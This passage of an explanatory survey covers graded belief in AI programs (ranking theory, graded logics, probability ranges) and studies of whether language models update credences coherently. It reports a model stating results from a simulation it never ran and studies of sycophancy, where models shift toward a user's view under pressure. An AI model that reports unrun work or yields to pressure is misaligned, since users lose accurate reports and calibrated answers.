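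Gürtler and Kaminski prove that the probability of discharging a sick patient never exceeds *q*, for any *q* and any number of rounds. Whenever the program discharges someone, the probability that this person is sick is at most *q*, so the average over all discharges is also at most *q*. This argument requires the program's probabilities to be correct, which they always are in pBLIMP because the same lines of code describe both the patient and the program's beliefs about the patient. The coffee robot, by contrast, could be wrong about where it started. But if the code overstates the test's accuracy and the real test is right only 80% of the time, the proof is still valid for the modeled hospital but may not hold for the real one.

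The language also stops the program from using information it does not have. In Gürtler and Kaminski's example, Bob must guess the result of a hidden coin toss. If an ordinary "if" statement could refer to the hidden coin, Bob could write "if it is heads, guess heads" and win every time. Ordinary tests can therefore refer only to observed variables.

### Easier environments

Another approach restricts the environment. According to an older result, no algorithm can compute, or even usefully approximate, the best probability of reaching a goal in every POMDP. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this probability can be approximated as closely as one likes in POMDPs where an agent that knows its exact state never loses track of it again. The coffee robot's POMDP is not in this class, because the robot loses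 track of its position with every move. It would be if a wheel counter showed how far the robot had gone.

Decidability also depends on the exact question. According to *Revealing POMDPs* (2025), an algorithm can decide whether an agent has a strategy that reaches a goal with probability 1, although this may take exponential time. No algorithm can decide in general whether the agent can reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Both questions are decidable in "revealing" POMDPs, where the agent keeps having a chance to learn its exact state, because the two questions have the same answer there.

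Engineers who can't restrict the environment usually settle for bounds rather than exact answers. Storm, a widely used program for checking probabilistic systems, explores some of the degrees of belief an agent could come to have (*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, 2026). This can take much longer than checking the same system when the agent can see its full state.

Liu and Belle (2026), in *Epistemic Modal Logic Meets Algebraic Model Counting*, address the smaller task of calculating an agent's credences after a given list of actions. In general this can involve infinite sums that no algorithm can evaluate. Their procedure always finishes, but it covers only yes-or-no facts and actions with fixed likelihoods, and it leaves out sensing. In their example, an agent has a credence of 0.5 that it is holding object A and, independently, 0.5 that it is holding B. It tries to pick up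 A, but half the time it picks up B instead without noticing, and drops A if it was holding it. Its credence that it is holding A falls to 0.375. The procedure translates the agent's beliefs once into a structure that makes many later questions quick to answer, though the translation may take exponential time. Liu and Belle have not implemented the procedure. It does not verify programs, but a verifier would have to do this calculation many times.

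### Credences about programs

Without a proof, programmers rely on testing and code review, which leave them with a credence that the program works. *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026) is a logic for such credences. Suppose Anne is 60% sure that program *p* makes B true whenever A holds, and 60% sure that program *q* makes D true whenever C holds. A third program runs *p* if A holds, *q* if C holds, and either one if both hold. Without further information, Anne should be no more than 20% sure that this program always makes B or D true. The rule α + β − 1 applies again because her doubts about *p* and *q* may concern entirely different situations. If she knows that the two claims are independent, she can be at least 36% sure, but independence is hard to know when the same person wrote both programs and tested them in the same way.

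## Grades of belief without exact probabilities

Anne's conclusion about the third program rested on two figures of 60%, and she may have had no good reason to prefer 60% to 50% or 75%. Go and Anderson (2026) note in *What I Disbelieve* that people lack reliable statistics for many everyday questions. Following the economist John Maynard Keynes, they also warn against assigning equal probabilities to possibilities out of ignorance. Someone who has been indoors all day might give rain a credence of 1/2 because it is either raining or not, but the same reasoning gives 1/3 if she lists rain, snow and dry weather.

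There may also be too many possibilities to calculate with, as in Renzo's choice between two trains. Several formalisms therefore keep degrees of belief but require less than a full probability distribution.

### Ranks

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranking functions in 1983. A ranking function assigns each possible world a whole number or infinity, which measures how firmly the agent disbelieves that this world is the actual one. At least one world has rank 0, meaning the agent does not disbelieve it at all. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. An agent believes a statement if its negation has a rank above 0, and the negation's rank is the firmness of the belief.

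Suppose a robot ranks the implausibility of a mug's location as 0 for cupboard A, 1 for B and 3 for C. It believes that the mug is in A with firmness 1, the rank of the least implausible alternative. It believes "A or B" with firmness 3, the rank of C. It believes "not in B" with firmness 1 and "not in C" with firmness 3, so it believes both together with firmness 1, the lower of the two.

Ranked beliefs are therefore closed under conjunction. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn point out in *Ranking Theory* that this holds wherever the designer sets the threshold for belief. If the designer requires firmness above 1, the robot believes only "A or B" and what follows from it. If the designer requires firmness above 3, the robot has no view about where the mug is. By contrast, a probability threshold of 0.95 led the robot to inconsistent beliefs.

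Closure can, however, lead a system to believe something that is probably false. Suppose that a warehouse has a hundred sensors, each of which fails independently with probability 0.01, and that the designer gives each failure rank 1. "At least one sensor has failed" then also has rank 1, so the system believes that all hundred work, although the probability of that is only 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Ranks behave like orders of magnitude, with rank *k* standing for a probability of about ε^*k*, where ε is tiny. When one adds such probabilities, the largest dominates, so the sum becomes a minimum of ranks. This approximation is good for a few unlikely possibilities but poor for a hundred.

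In a fair lottery, ranks that treat all tickets alike must all be 0, because some ticket wins. The agent then neither believes nor disbelieves that any given ticket will win. Go and Anderson mistakenly write that ranking theory lets an agent firmly disbelieve that each ticket will win while believing that one of them will. The rank of "some ticket wins" is the lowest of the tickets' ranks, so an agent who disbelieved that each ticket would win would also disbelieve that any ticket would.

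### Changing ranks

An agent that learns a statement also chooses how firmly to accept it. It shifts the ranks of all worlds where the statement is true by a single amount, so that the lowest becomes 0. It shifts the ranks of all worlds where the statement is false by a single amount, so that the lowest equals the chosen firmness. Differences in rank within each group stay the same, as probability ratios do under Jeffrey's rule.

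Suppose the robot looks into cupboard A in poor light, sees no mug and accepts "not in A" with firmness 2. Its owner then says that the mug is in A, and the robot accepts this with firmness 1.

| Where the mug is | Rank at first | After "not in A" | After "in A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The robot first believes the mug is in cupboard A, then B, then A again. The AGM postulates do not specify how the robot should order the cupboards after the first change. Ranks determine this order, so the robot can keep revising any belief whose rank is finite.

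Ranks can also represent what an agent would believe after learning something unexpected. In an example from Kern-Isberner and colleagues, you know nothing about Tweetie but do not think it is a penguin. When you learn that Tweetie is a bird, you come to believe that it can fly. When you then learn, with firmness 1, that it is a penguin, you come to believe that it cannot. You reach this conclusion without being told anything about flying, because your original ranks already made a flying penguin less plausible than a flightless one.

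The numerical ranks need some justification. Kern-Isberner and colleagues report that one can measure an agent's ranks by observing how it gives up beliefs one after another. If it does so as the theory prescribes, its behaviour determines its ranks up to a multiplicative constant. Ranks of 0, 1 and 3 are then equivalent to 0, 2 and 6, so a firmness of 2 in one agent need not mean the same as a firmness of 2 in another. This is a problem when agents pool their beliefs.

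Go and Anderson asked people for ranks directly in six experiments. The first two, with 168 students online and 63 in a laboratory, used questions such as which languages people speak in Quebec and what music a co-worker likes at karaoke. Participants gave reliable ranks, and in a learning task their ranks matched the objective probabilities better than their own probability estimates did. But they did not follow the rule for "or", which is to take the lower rank. They averaged the ranks, so someone who gave B rank 1 and C rank 3 would tend to give "B or C" about 2 instead of 1. In the lottery task they also disbelieved both a statement and its negation, which the theory forbids. A designer who wants ranks from human experts should therefore ask about single possibilities and let the program work out the rest.

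### Programs that test ranks

In *From Knowledge-Based Programs to Graded Belief-Based Programs, Part I*, Laverny and Lang (2005) let a robot's program branch on how firmly the robot believes something. They used ranks instead of probabilities because probability is hard to combine with logic and a few grades are often enough.

In one of their examples, an agent looking for the railway station asks passers-by until it believes either "left" or "right" with firmness 2. A confident answer counts as 2, a hesitant one as 1, and "I have no clue" as 0. To update on an answer, the agent adds the answer's rank for each world to its own rank for that world, then subtracts the lowest total from every total so that some world has rank 0 again. Two hesitant answers of "right" give firmness 2, while a hesitant "right" and a hesitant "left" cancel out.

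Weak evidence therefore adds up. It would not under the revision rule in the mug example, because that rule sets the agent's final firmness, so accepting "right" twice with firmness 1 leaves it at 1. Jeffrey's rule likewise sets the final probabilities, whereas evidence can add up when the agent conditions on sensor reports.

With only two directions, a Bayesian would also count the lead of one side over the other. If hesitant answers are right 80% of the time, like the coffee sensor's readings, a lead of two means a credence of about 0.94. A confident answer should therefore count as two hesitant ones only if it is right about 94% of the time. With well-chosen grades, the agent loses nothing by using ranks to decide when to stop, but it can't predict how long that will take. Laverny and Lang can say only that the program may never stop, since the answers might alternate for ever. With probabilities,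 one can also calculate that it stops with probability 1, after about 2.9 hesitant answers on average.

Ranks also apply to unreliable actions. Suppose a robot tries to put block A on block B, and failure has rank 1. If the robot cannot see the result and starts with no idea where A is, then after *n* attempts it believes with firmness *n* that A is on B. This assumes that the failures are independent. If they are not, Laverny and Lang suggest adding a hidden variable. For example, if the arm may be jammed, with rank 1, and a jammed arm always fails, the firmness of the robot's belief stays at 1 however often it tries.

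In their longest example, an agent takes an egg, smells it, and breaks it into a bowl if it believes the egg is good. The possibility that the egg is rotten has rank 1, so the agent starts out believing with firmness 1 that it is good. Smelling is fallible and changes that firmness by 1. A good smell raises it to 2, and a bad smell lowers it to 0, so the agent leaves that egg out. After three eggs that smell good, the agent believes with firmness 2 that the bowl is fine, the same firmness as after one egg.

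The agent's firmness is a poor guide to how many eggs to risk, because it remains 2 as the cook adds eggs. Suppose that one egg in ten is rotten and the nose is wrong one time in ten. Each egg that smells good is then rotten with probability 1/82, so the chance of a spoiled bowl is 1.2% after one egg, 3.6% after three and about 14% after twelve. This increase matters to a cook who would have to throw away the whole bowl.

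Ranks also reduce only some of the computation. To find a statement's probability, a program must in principle add up the probabilities of all the worlds where the statement is true, but to find its rank, the program needs only the least exceptional of those worlds. Kern-Isberner and colleagues say that this arithmetic takes much less effort. But Laverny and Lang show that testing a branching condition is still coNP-hard, and the robot has to do this at run time.

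The alternative is to work out in advance what to do after every series of observations. This turns the railway program into a graph with only five nodes. But for a program that finds and repairs faulty components in a machine, the plan can grow exponentially with the number of components, even though the program always stops after fewer than two actions per component.

### Counting exceptions

Another family of logics uses counts instead of ranks. In *PSPACE Reasoning for Graded Modal Logics*, a graded operator means that a statement is true in all but at most *n* of the worlds the agent considers possible. According to *Neighbourhood semantics for graded modal logic* (2021), van der Hoek and Meyer interpret such operators as a graded epistemic logic, in which an agent accepts a statement with at most *n* exceptions.

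Suppose the mug may be in any of ten cupboards, and the robot accepts a statement if it is false in at most one of these ten cases. The robot accepts "not in cupboard 1" and "not in cupboard 2", but not their conjunction, which is false in two cases. So the robot can accept two statements without accepting their conjunction, much as it can with a probability threshold. If the ten cases are equally probable, the robot's rule is the same as accepting statements with a probability of at least 0.9.

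The designer does not have to supply probabilities, but the count gives every world equal weight, so it is as sensitive to irrelevant detail as stable sets are. Once the designer adds the hall light to the model, "not in cupboard 1" has two exceptions, and the robot stops accepting it. The count also cannot represent a slightly unreliable report, because a world either remains possible or does not.

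### Weighing what a group has been told

Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) start from stored statements instead of worlds. Each agent has a belief base, which is a list of weighted statements. A group pools its members' bases by adding the weights. The implausibility of a world is the total weight of the stored statements that are false there, so the weights produce something like a ranking. The group's degree of belief in a conclusion is how much information one can remove from the pool, no matter which information, and still leave the group able to deduce the conclusion.

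Their example is a committee that must decide whether a project is fundable. All four members believe that it is fundable exactly if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Ann thinks that the idea is innovative and Cath that it is not. Bob thinks that the team is strong and John that it is not. The weights below are invented:

- Each member gives the rule weight 3.
- Ann gives her opinion weight 4, and Bob gives his weight 2.
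- Cath gives hers weight 1, and John gives his weight 2.

Ann and Bob together believe with degree 1 that the project is fundable, because removing Bob's opinion, which has weight 2, is enough to block the conclusion. Cath and John believe with degree 2 that it is not fundable. Either of their reasons is sufficient on its own, so blocking their conclusion requires removing both, which have a total weight of 3. Cath and John are therefore surer than Ann and Bob, although Ann is the most confident of the four.

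If all four committee members pool their beliefs, the result is inconsistent. Lorini and Rozplokhas measure the disagreement by how much information one must remove to make the pool consistent, which here is 1 + 2 = 3. Up to degree 2, the committee believes everything, including contradictions. Above degree 2, it believes that the idea is innovative, with degree 5, but has no view on whether to fund the project. A program must therefore check for disagreement before using these degrees.

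Adding weights assumes that the members are independent and use the same scale. If Cath and John had both read the same critical review, the sum would count it twice. As with ranks, members may use different scales, so a weight of 2 from a cautious member may represent more confidence than a 4 from a bold one. Reasoning in the logic is PSPACE-complete.

### Distance and skill

Some logics grade an agent's ability to tell worlds apart. One version assigns a degree of similarity to each pair of worlds, and an agent knows something to degree *r* if it is true in every world at least *r*-similar to the actual one. In Naumov and Tao's truck example, the truck's know-how similarly depended on the precision of its radar.

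Liang and Wáng (2025), in *Epistemic Skills Reasoning About Knowledge and Oblivion*, replace the single number with a set of skills. For each pair of worlds, the model lists the skills that do not help to tell them apart. The paper's example classifies planets by size, distance from the sun and whether they have a moon. An observer who can judge only distance cannot tell Earth from Mercury, Venus or Mars. If she also learns to detect moons, she knows that the planet is Earth or Mars, which she could not tell apart even with all three skills. If she loses the ability to detect moons, she loses that knowledge.

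The operators most useful to a designer choosing equipment express whether some additional set of skills would let an agent know a statement. Adding them raises the complexity of model checking from polynomial time to PSPACE-complete.

These degrees do not represent likelihood, however. A planet that the observer cannot rule out prevents her from knowing, no matter how improbable it is. She can lose knowledge by losing a skill, for example when a sensor breaks, but the logic does not cover a working sensor that gives a misleading reading.

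### Lower and upper probabilities

Another approach keeps probabilities without requiring them to be exact. It represents an agent's uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, as in DSp. The lower probability of a statement is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest (strictly, the greatest lower bound and least upper bound of those values). Anne's "at least 20%" was a lower probability.

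Suppose the robot's designer can say only that the probability of a wet gripper is between 0.05 and 0.2. Grasping a glass worth 10 at once then has an expected cost between 0.925 and 2.2, while drying the gripper first costs 1.5. Either action could have the lower expected cost, so the designer needs a more exact probability or an added rule, such as choosing the action with the better worst case. The range is enough to decide for the other two objects. For the vase worth 50, grasping at once costs at least 4.6 and drying first costs 3.5, so the robot should dry the gripper. For a paper cup worth 2, it should grasp at once.

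If an agent believes every statement whose lower probability passes a threshold, it can still believe two statements without believing their conjunction, since exact probabilities are a special case of ranges. Evidence usually accumulates, so if a sensor that is right nine times in ten reports "wet" twice, a range from 0.05 to 0.2 becomes about 0.81 to 0.95. But a robot that starts with the whole range from 0 to 1 will never narrow it with such a sensor, because no reading changes a probability of 0 or 1. Ranks work better for an agent that starts in complete ignorance. With ranks, the railway agent formed a belief after one hesitant answer.

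Evidence can even widen the range of your credence. Someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose bias you do not know at all. Your credence that the first landed heads is exactly 0.5. You then learn that the two coins landed the same way. If the second coin lands heads with probability *x*, your new credence that the first landed heads is also *x*, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

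*Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) presents a logic that can express such ranges. In fuzzy logic, statements have degrees of truth from 0 to 1. In the paper's logic, ordinary events are still either true or false, but the degree of truth of "*p* is probable for agent A" is A's credence in *p*. The knowledge operator, applied to such a statement, takes its lowest value over all the worlds the agent cannot rule out, which gives a lower probability. A companion operator gives the upper one. Similar operators cover the possible outcomes of an action.

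In one example, bidding agent A has made a bid that may reveal a strong hand, and does not know how confident agent B now is that A's hand is strong. Suppose A thinks B's credence could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9, so the lower value is 0.6 and the upper value is 0.9. "The lower value is not much below 0.7" then has a truth degree of 0.9, because 0.6 falls short of 0.7 by 0.1. Another operator turns this into the yes-or-no statement "the lower value is at least 0.7", which is false.

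Deciding whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete over finitely branching models, where each action has finitely many outcomes and each agent considers finitely many possibilities at a time. Without this restriction, an action might have infinitely many outcomes that give *p* the probabilities 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so the upper probability of *p* would be 1 although no outcome makes *p* certain. The restriction makes no difference for formulas that don't multiply or divide probabilities.

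Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár also identify two kinds of if-then rules for which a program can check in polynomial time whether a set of them is consistent. Roughly, one kind is about lower probabilities and the other about upper ones. A designer can use these rules to compare how likely a rival is to fold after two different bids, but not to state a threshold such as "at least 0.7", which robots' programs usually test. The logic also doesn't specify how an agent's credences change after an observation, so the designer has to build that into the model.

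### Comparing the families

The computational demands of reasoning listed in the table are for different problems, so they do not show which formalism is fastest. The first row gives exact credences for comparison.

| Grades | Closed under conjunction? | Does weak evidence add up? | Can one compute expected cost? | Inputs | Cost of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credences | Not with a threshold below 1 | Yes | Yes | A probability for each world | Updating is NP-hard |
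| Ranks | Yes | Yes, if the agent adds ranks | No | A whole number for each world | Testing a belief in a program is coNP-hard |
| Counted exceptions | No | No | Only if all worlds are equally probable | A list of worlds and a tolerated number | PSPACE |
| Weighted belief bases | Yes | Yes | No | A weight for each stored statement | PSPACE-complete |
| Distances or skills | Yes | No | No | A similarity or set of skills for each pair of worlds | Model checking from polynomial time to PSPACE-complete |
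| Lower and upper probabilities | Not with a threshold below 1 | Usually | As a range | Bounds on probabilities | PSPACE-complete over finitely branching models |

Ranks and ranges of probability can be used together. Suppose a designer decides that rank 1 covers probabilities from about 0.03 to 0.3, and the robot gives "wet" rank 1. For the vase worth 50, drying first is better across that whole range, so the robot can decide from the rank alone. For the glass, the break-even credence is about 0.12, well inside the range, so the robot needs a finer estimate or a reading from its moisture sensor.

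## Whether language models hold and revise coherent degrees of belief

Researchers have to choose what to count as a language model's degree of belief before they can test whether it changes as it should. In a program that uses probabilities, ranks or ranges, the designer decides where to store the agent's degrees of belief and what they mean. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word, and has no such store. Asked how likely rain is tomorrow, it may answer "70%", but it has no variable for rain with the value 0.7.

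### Reading a credence off a model

The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask for a number. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked several models for a percentage, and also asked how many times out of ten the model would call the statement true. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability it gave after seeing evidence typically differed from the one calculated from its other answers using Bayes' rule by 0.26 with percentages and 0.51 with counts out of ten.

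Another way to estimate a model's credence in a statement is to multiply the probabilities it gives to each token, which gives the probability of the whole sentence. But *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that these probabilities concern the next token, while a credence concerns a complete statement. "Hens lay eggs" and "female chickens produce eggs" state the same fact, but the first wording is more probable, and a long true sentence can be less probable than a short false one.

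Researchers can also look inside the network with a probe, a small statistical model that predicts some fact from the network's internal numbers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu trained probes to predict hidden facts about games that language models were playing, such as an opponent's card. Because they trained each probe on the true answers, it shows how accurately a simple formula can predict those answers from the internal numbers, whether or not the model uses that information.

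A model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and the results of probes can disagree because they measure different things. A model that has learned to sound modest may state 60% confidence while its token probabilities strongly favour "yes". In four of Sobotka and colleagues' five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers.

### Whether the numbers fit together

If the probability a model states is its degree of belief, it should not depend on the wording of the question. A model that gives 0.7 to "the bill will pass" and 0.4 to "the bill will not pass" fails this test, because the two should add up to 1. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) applies the test to simulated agents that update after hearing other agents' opinions. It replaces the claim with its negation and every probability *p* in the prompt with 1 − *p*, keeps the evidence the same,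 and checks whether the answers to the two versions add up to 1. A model that always answered 0.5 would pass, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used a broader test based on the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If exactly one of A and B will occur, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B should be willing to pay 1.1 for two bets that together return 1. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. They checked whether the models gave the same event the same probability under different descriptions, whether the probabilities of exclusive alternatives added up to 1, and whether a broader event was at least as probable as a narrower one.

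When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, over half of the scenarios contained a violation of the rules of probability for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one in 30 scenarios for Gemma. They infer that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that every conversation draws on. An agent that opens a new chat for each subtask could therefore use one probability of rain in one subtask and a different one in the next, without any new information about the weather.

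A coherent agent should also expect its credence to stay the same, on average, after new evidence. The coffee robot with a credence of 0.5 and a sensor that is right 80% of the time will go to 0.8 or 0.2 after one reading, with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. An agent that expects its credence to rise should raise it now. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a version of this condition, called the martingale property, and cites a 2024 finding by Falck and colleagues that language models of the time violated it on simulated data. It adds that a researcher who sees only samples of a model's predictions cannot easily separate a change in the underlying probabilities from sampling noise.

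### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how well a model's changes of credence follow from its own probabilities. They compare two candidate statements, *c*₁ and *c*₂, before and after some evidence *x*:

- expected update = log [P(*x* | *c*₁) / P(*x* | *c*₂)]
- observed update = log [P(*c*₁ | *x*) / P(*c*₂ | *x*)] − log [P(*c*₁) / P(*c*₂)]

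By Bayes' rule, the observed and expected updates are equal. The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between these updates over many cases. It is 1 if the observed updates increase linearly with the expected ones and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

In one of their examples, the candidates are "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and the same sentence with William Shakespeare, and the evidence is "I prefer reading social observers". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model at first gives Shakespeare twice the probability of Austen, and gives the evidence twice the probability if it comes from an Austen reader. After reading the evidence, it should give the two authors equal probability. If it instead makes Austen 0.7 times as likely as Shakespeare, the odds for Austen have grown by a factor of 1.4, not 2. The observed update is then log 1.4, about 0.34, and the expected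 one is log 2, about 0.69. The comparison doesn't require any facts about real Austen readers, because every number comes from the model.

Imran and colleagues computed this for 6,460 cases in ten categories, using token probabilities. Their models came from five families and were only pretrained, so they had learned to predict text but had not been trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the smallest and largest model they list for each family. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

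| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope of observed against expected updates | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.0 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
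| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

Larger models were more coherent. The correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size was 0.906, and the coefficient also rose significantly with scores on four of six standard ability tests. Training the same Pythia models for longer had no significant effect.

But even the best model moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, and every model changed its probabilities too little. The highest slope in the table is 0.48, where 1 would mean updates of the right size. Scatter flattens such a slope, but the updates of the largest Qwen model still varied only about 65% as much as they should have.

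The coefficient cannot detect updates that are too small by a constant factor, because a correlation ignores scale. Suppose the coffee robot always changed its log-odds by half the correct amount, so that each positive reading doubled the odds instead of multiplying them by 4. Its coefficient would still be 1, but after three positive readings its credence would be 0.89 instead of 0.985. It would need five positive readings in a row to pass 0.95, instead of the three a Bayesian needs.

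An earlier study found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Imran and colleagues suggest this may be because it measured errors instead of correlations. Atwell and colleagues also measured errors, and saw little effect of model size. With percentages, the typical error was 0.31 for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, 0.45 for Mistral with 7 billion, 0.26 for Phi-4 with 14 billion and 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models seem to get the pattern of updates more nearly right, but the amounts by which they update improve less reliably.

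### Updating with and without written reasoning

Filbry and colleagues tested whether models could update a full probability distribution as evidence came in and use it to choose the next experiment. In a game of twenty questions, the model had to identify one of 40 animals. The researchers compared its probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal. In ProteinWorld, a test they invented, the model could run up to six experiments to work out which of eight fictional protein classes a sample belonged to. The prompt gave the prior probabilities and the exact distribution of each measurement, so there was one correct set of probabilities after each result.

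Five models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 35B) first had to give their probabilities straight away, without reasoning. All five drifted far from the Bayesian answer after a few experiments, and in both tests their probability for the true answer ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian who chose its own experiments. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often picked the right protein but gave it a probability that was much too high or too low.

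The three newer models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. When they did, they were almost exact on the simple version of ProteinWorld. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout, and it stayed mostly consistent with its own judgments over ten questions in the animal game. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes, and the models often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

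In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the answer, so it has to be found by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but without tools it reported results from a simulation it had not run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian. Filbry and colleagues conclude that current models with suitable tools could already make complex belief updates in scientific work.

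This fits with the findings of Imran and colleagues better than the headline results suggest. They found a trend with size among small pretrained models, but the slopes show that even the best of these models were still far from Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues measured the distance from Bayes' rule in somewhat larger and mostly newer models, and found it large when the models answered at once. Calculating in writing or in code closed the gap. That ability is different from having credences that shift in the right proportion without calculation, just as a doctor can apply Bayes' rule with a calculator and still misjudge a test result in conversation.

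The calculation also depends on the probabilities it uses. ProteinWorld supplies all of them, whereas a scientist or a household robot has to estimate most. The results also come from particular models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and newer models may not need the same help.

### Long interactions

Sobotka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B three games in which the models had to infer something hidden. In one, the model played repeated rounds against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The others were a form of poker and The Chameleon, in which players try to find the one who does not know a secret word. The researchers computed the coherence coefficient for both the models' stated beliefs and the beliefs that the probes found. Their version compares belief updates with the game's true likelihoods, such as how often each type of opponent plays each action,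 instead of the model's own likelihoods.

At first the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than the stated ones. In the repeated game, Llama's internal updates were also about the right size in early rounds. The internal beliefs then became less coherent. Their coefficient had fallen below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon, and the updates became too small. Some of this decline could come from the probes, since small errors matter more on a logarithmic scale when a credence is close to 0 or 1, but the stated beliefs, which involve no probe, also became less coherent.

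The models' memory of the game was uneven. In Llama, the probes recovered the opponent's first and latest actions most easily and its actions in the middle rounds least easily. An opponent who knew this could behave well at the start and the end and cheat in between.

The models also made poor use of their internal beliefs. In the repeated game, choosing the best reply to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, this would have gained 96% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's strategy. Putting the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not reliably raise their scores. So a low score in a game does not show that the model lacked the right degree of belief, because it may have failed to act on that belief sensibly.

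### Evidence and pressure

A model may change its answer because a user has given it a reason or because the user wants a different answer. The usual test for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, counts how often a model changes its answer after the user disagrees. But the user's opinion can be evidence, so some of these changes are rational.

Atwell and colleagues separate the two by asking for a probability three times, once with no opinion in the prompt, once with a named stranger's opinion, and once with the same opinion presented as the user's own. The difference between the last two probabilities measures sycophancy. The tasks were to forecast how a conversation would end, judge whether an action was moral, and judge whether it was acceptable in a given country. The paper reports changes in log odds, and the table converts some of these into the change in a credence that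 starts at 0.5.

| Model | After a stranger's opinion | Extra effect of the user holding it, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The smallest model shifted toward the user's opinion but not the stranger's. GPT-4o mini mostly responded to an opinion the same way whether it came from the user or the stranger. The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than the stranger, which is reasonable for these tasks but would not be for a question about the user's own headache.

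Atwell and colleagues find that sycophancy can bring a model's updates closer to Bayes' rule. If the model has updated too little on the evidence, a push from the user may happen to move it closer to the right probability. If it has updated too far, a push in the same direction makes its error worse. Researchers therefore can't measure sycophancy by errors alone.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of claims such as that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, without offering any evidence against them. They used social pressure, such as telling the model that partners must share beliefs, and philosophical arguments, such as that a model's convictions are only statistics about its training data. They compared models available in October 2025 with successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The newer models resisted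 for longer, and some rejected social pressure that had worked on their predecessors, but none maintained its position throughout the conversations.

The philosophical argument has some merit, since a reason to doubt one's own reliability is a kind of evidence. But it applies equally to every claim the model makes, so it gives the model no reason to believe the Earth is flat rather than round. Some versions of the AGM theory of belief revision protect a core of beliefs from change, and that core would presumably include arithmetic.

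Sokol and colleagues used a demanding test, counting a model as giving way at a given turn if it agreed or suspended judgment in any of five runs. They did not put people through the same conversations, and they note that a model might be playing along. The results show that the models' expressed commitments can change, but not how often an ordinary user would change them.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests a related skill, tracking someone else's changes of mind. Its 2,400 simulated histories each follow a user through 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the user learns something new, and in others the conversation pushes toward a change of view without new information. The most useful score is the rate at which the model updates its picture of the user when there is evidence, minus the rate when there is none. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored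 0.63, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.58, GPT-4o 0.42 and the smaller Llama 3 0.19. These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

They also report that models better at tracking real changes are worse at resisting drift. This trade-off is doubtful because the drift score falls when the model's update matches the direction of the user's actual change. If the user does not change, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does. If the user changes slightly and the model follows correctly, the score is close to zero. A model may therefore get a low drift score because it tracks users well.

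### Training models to update

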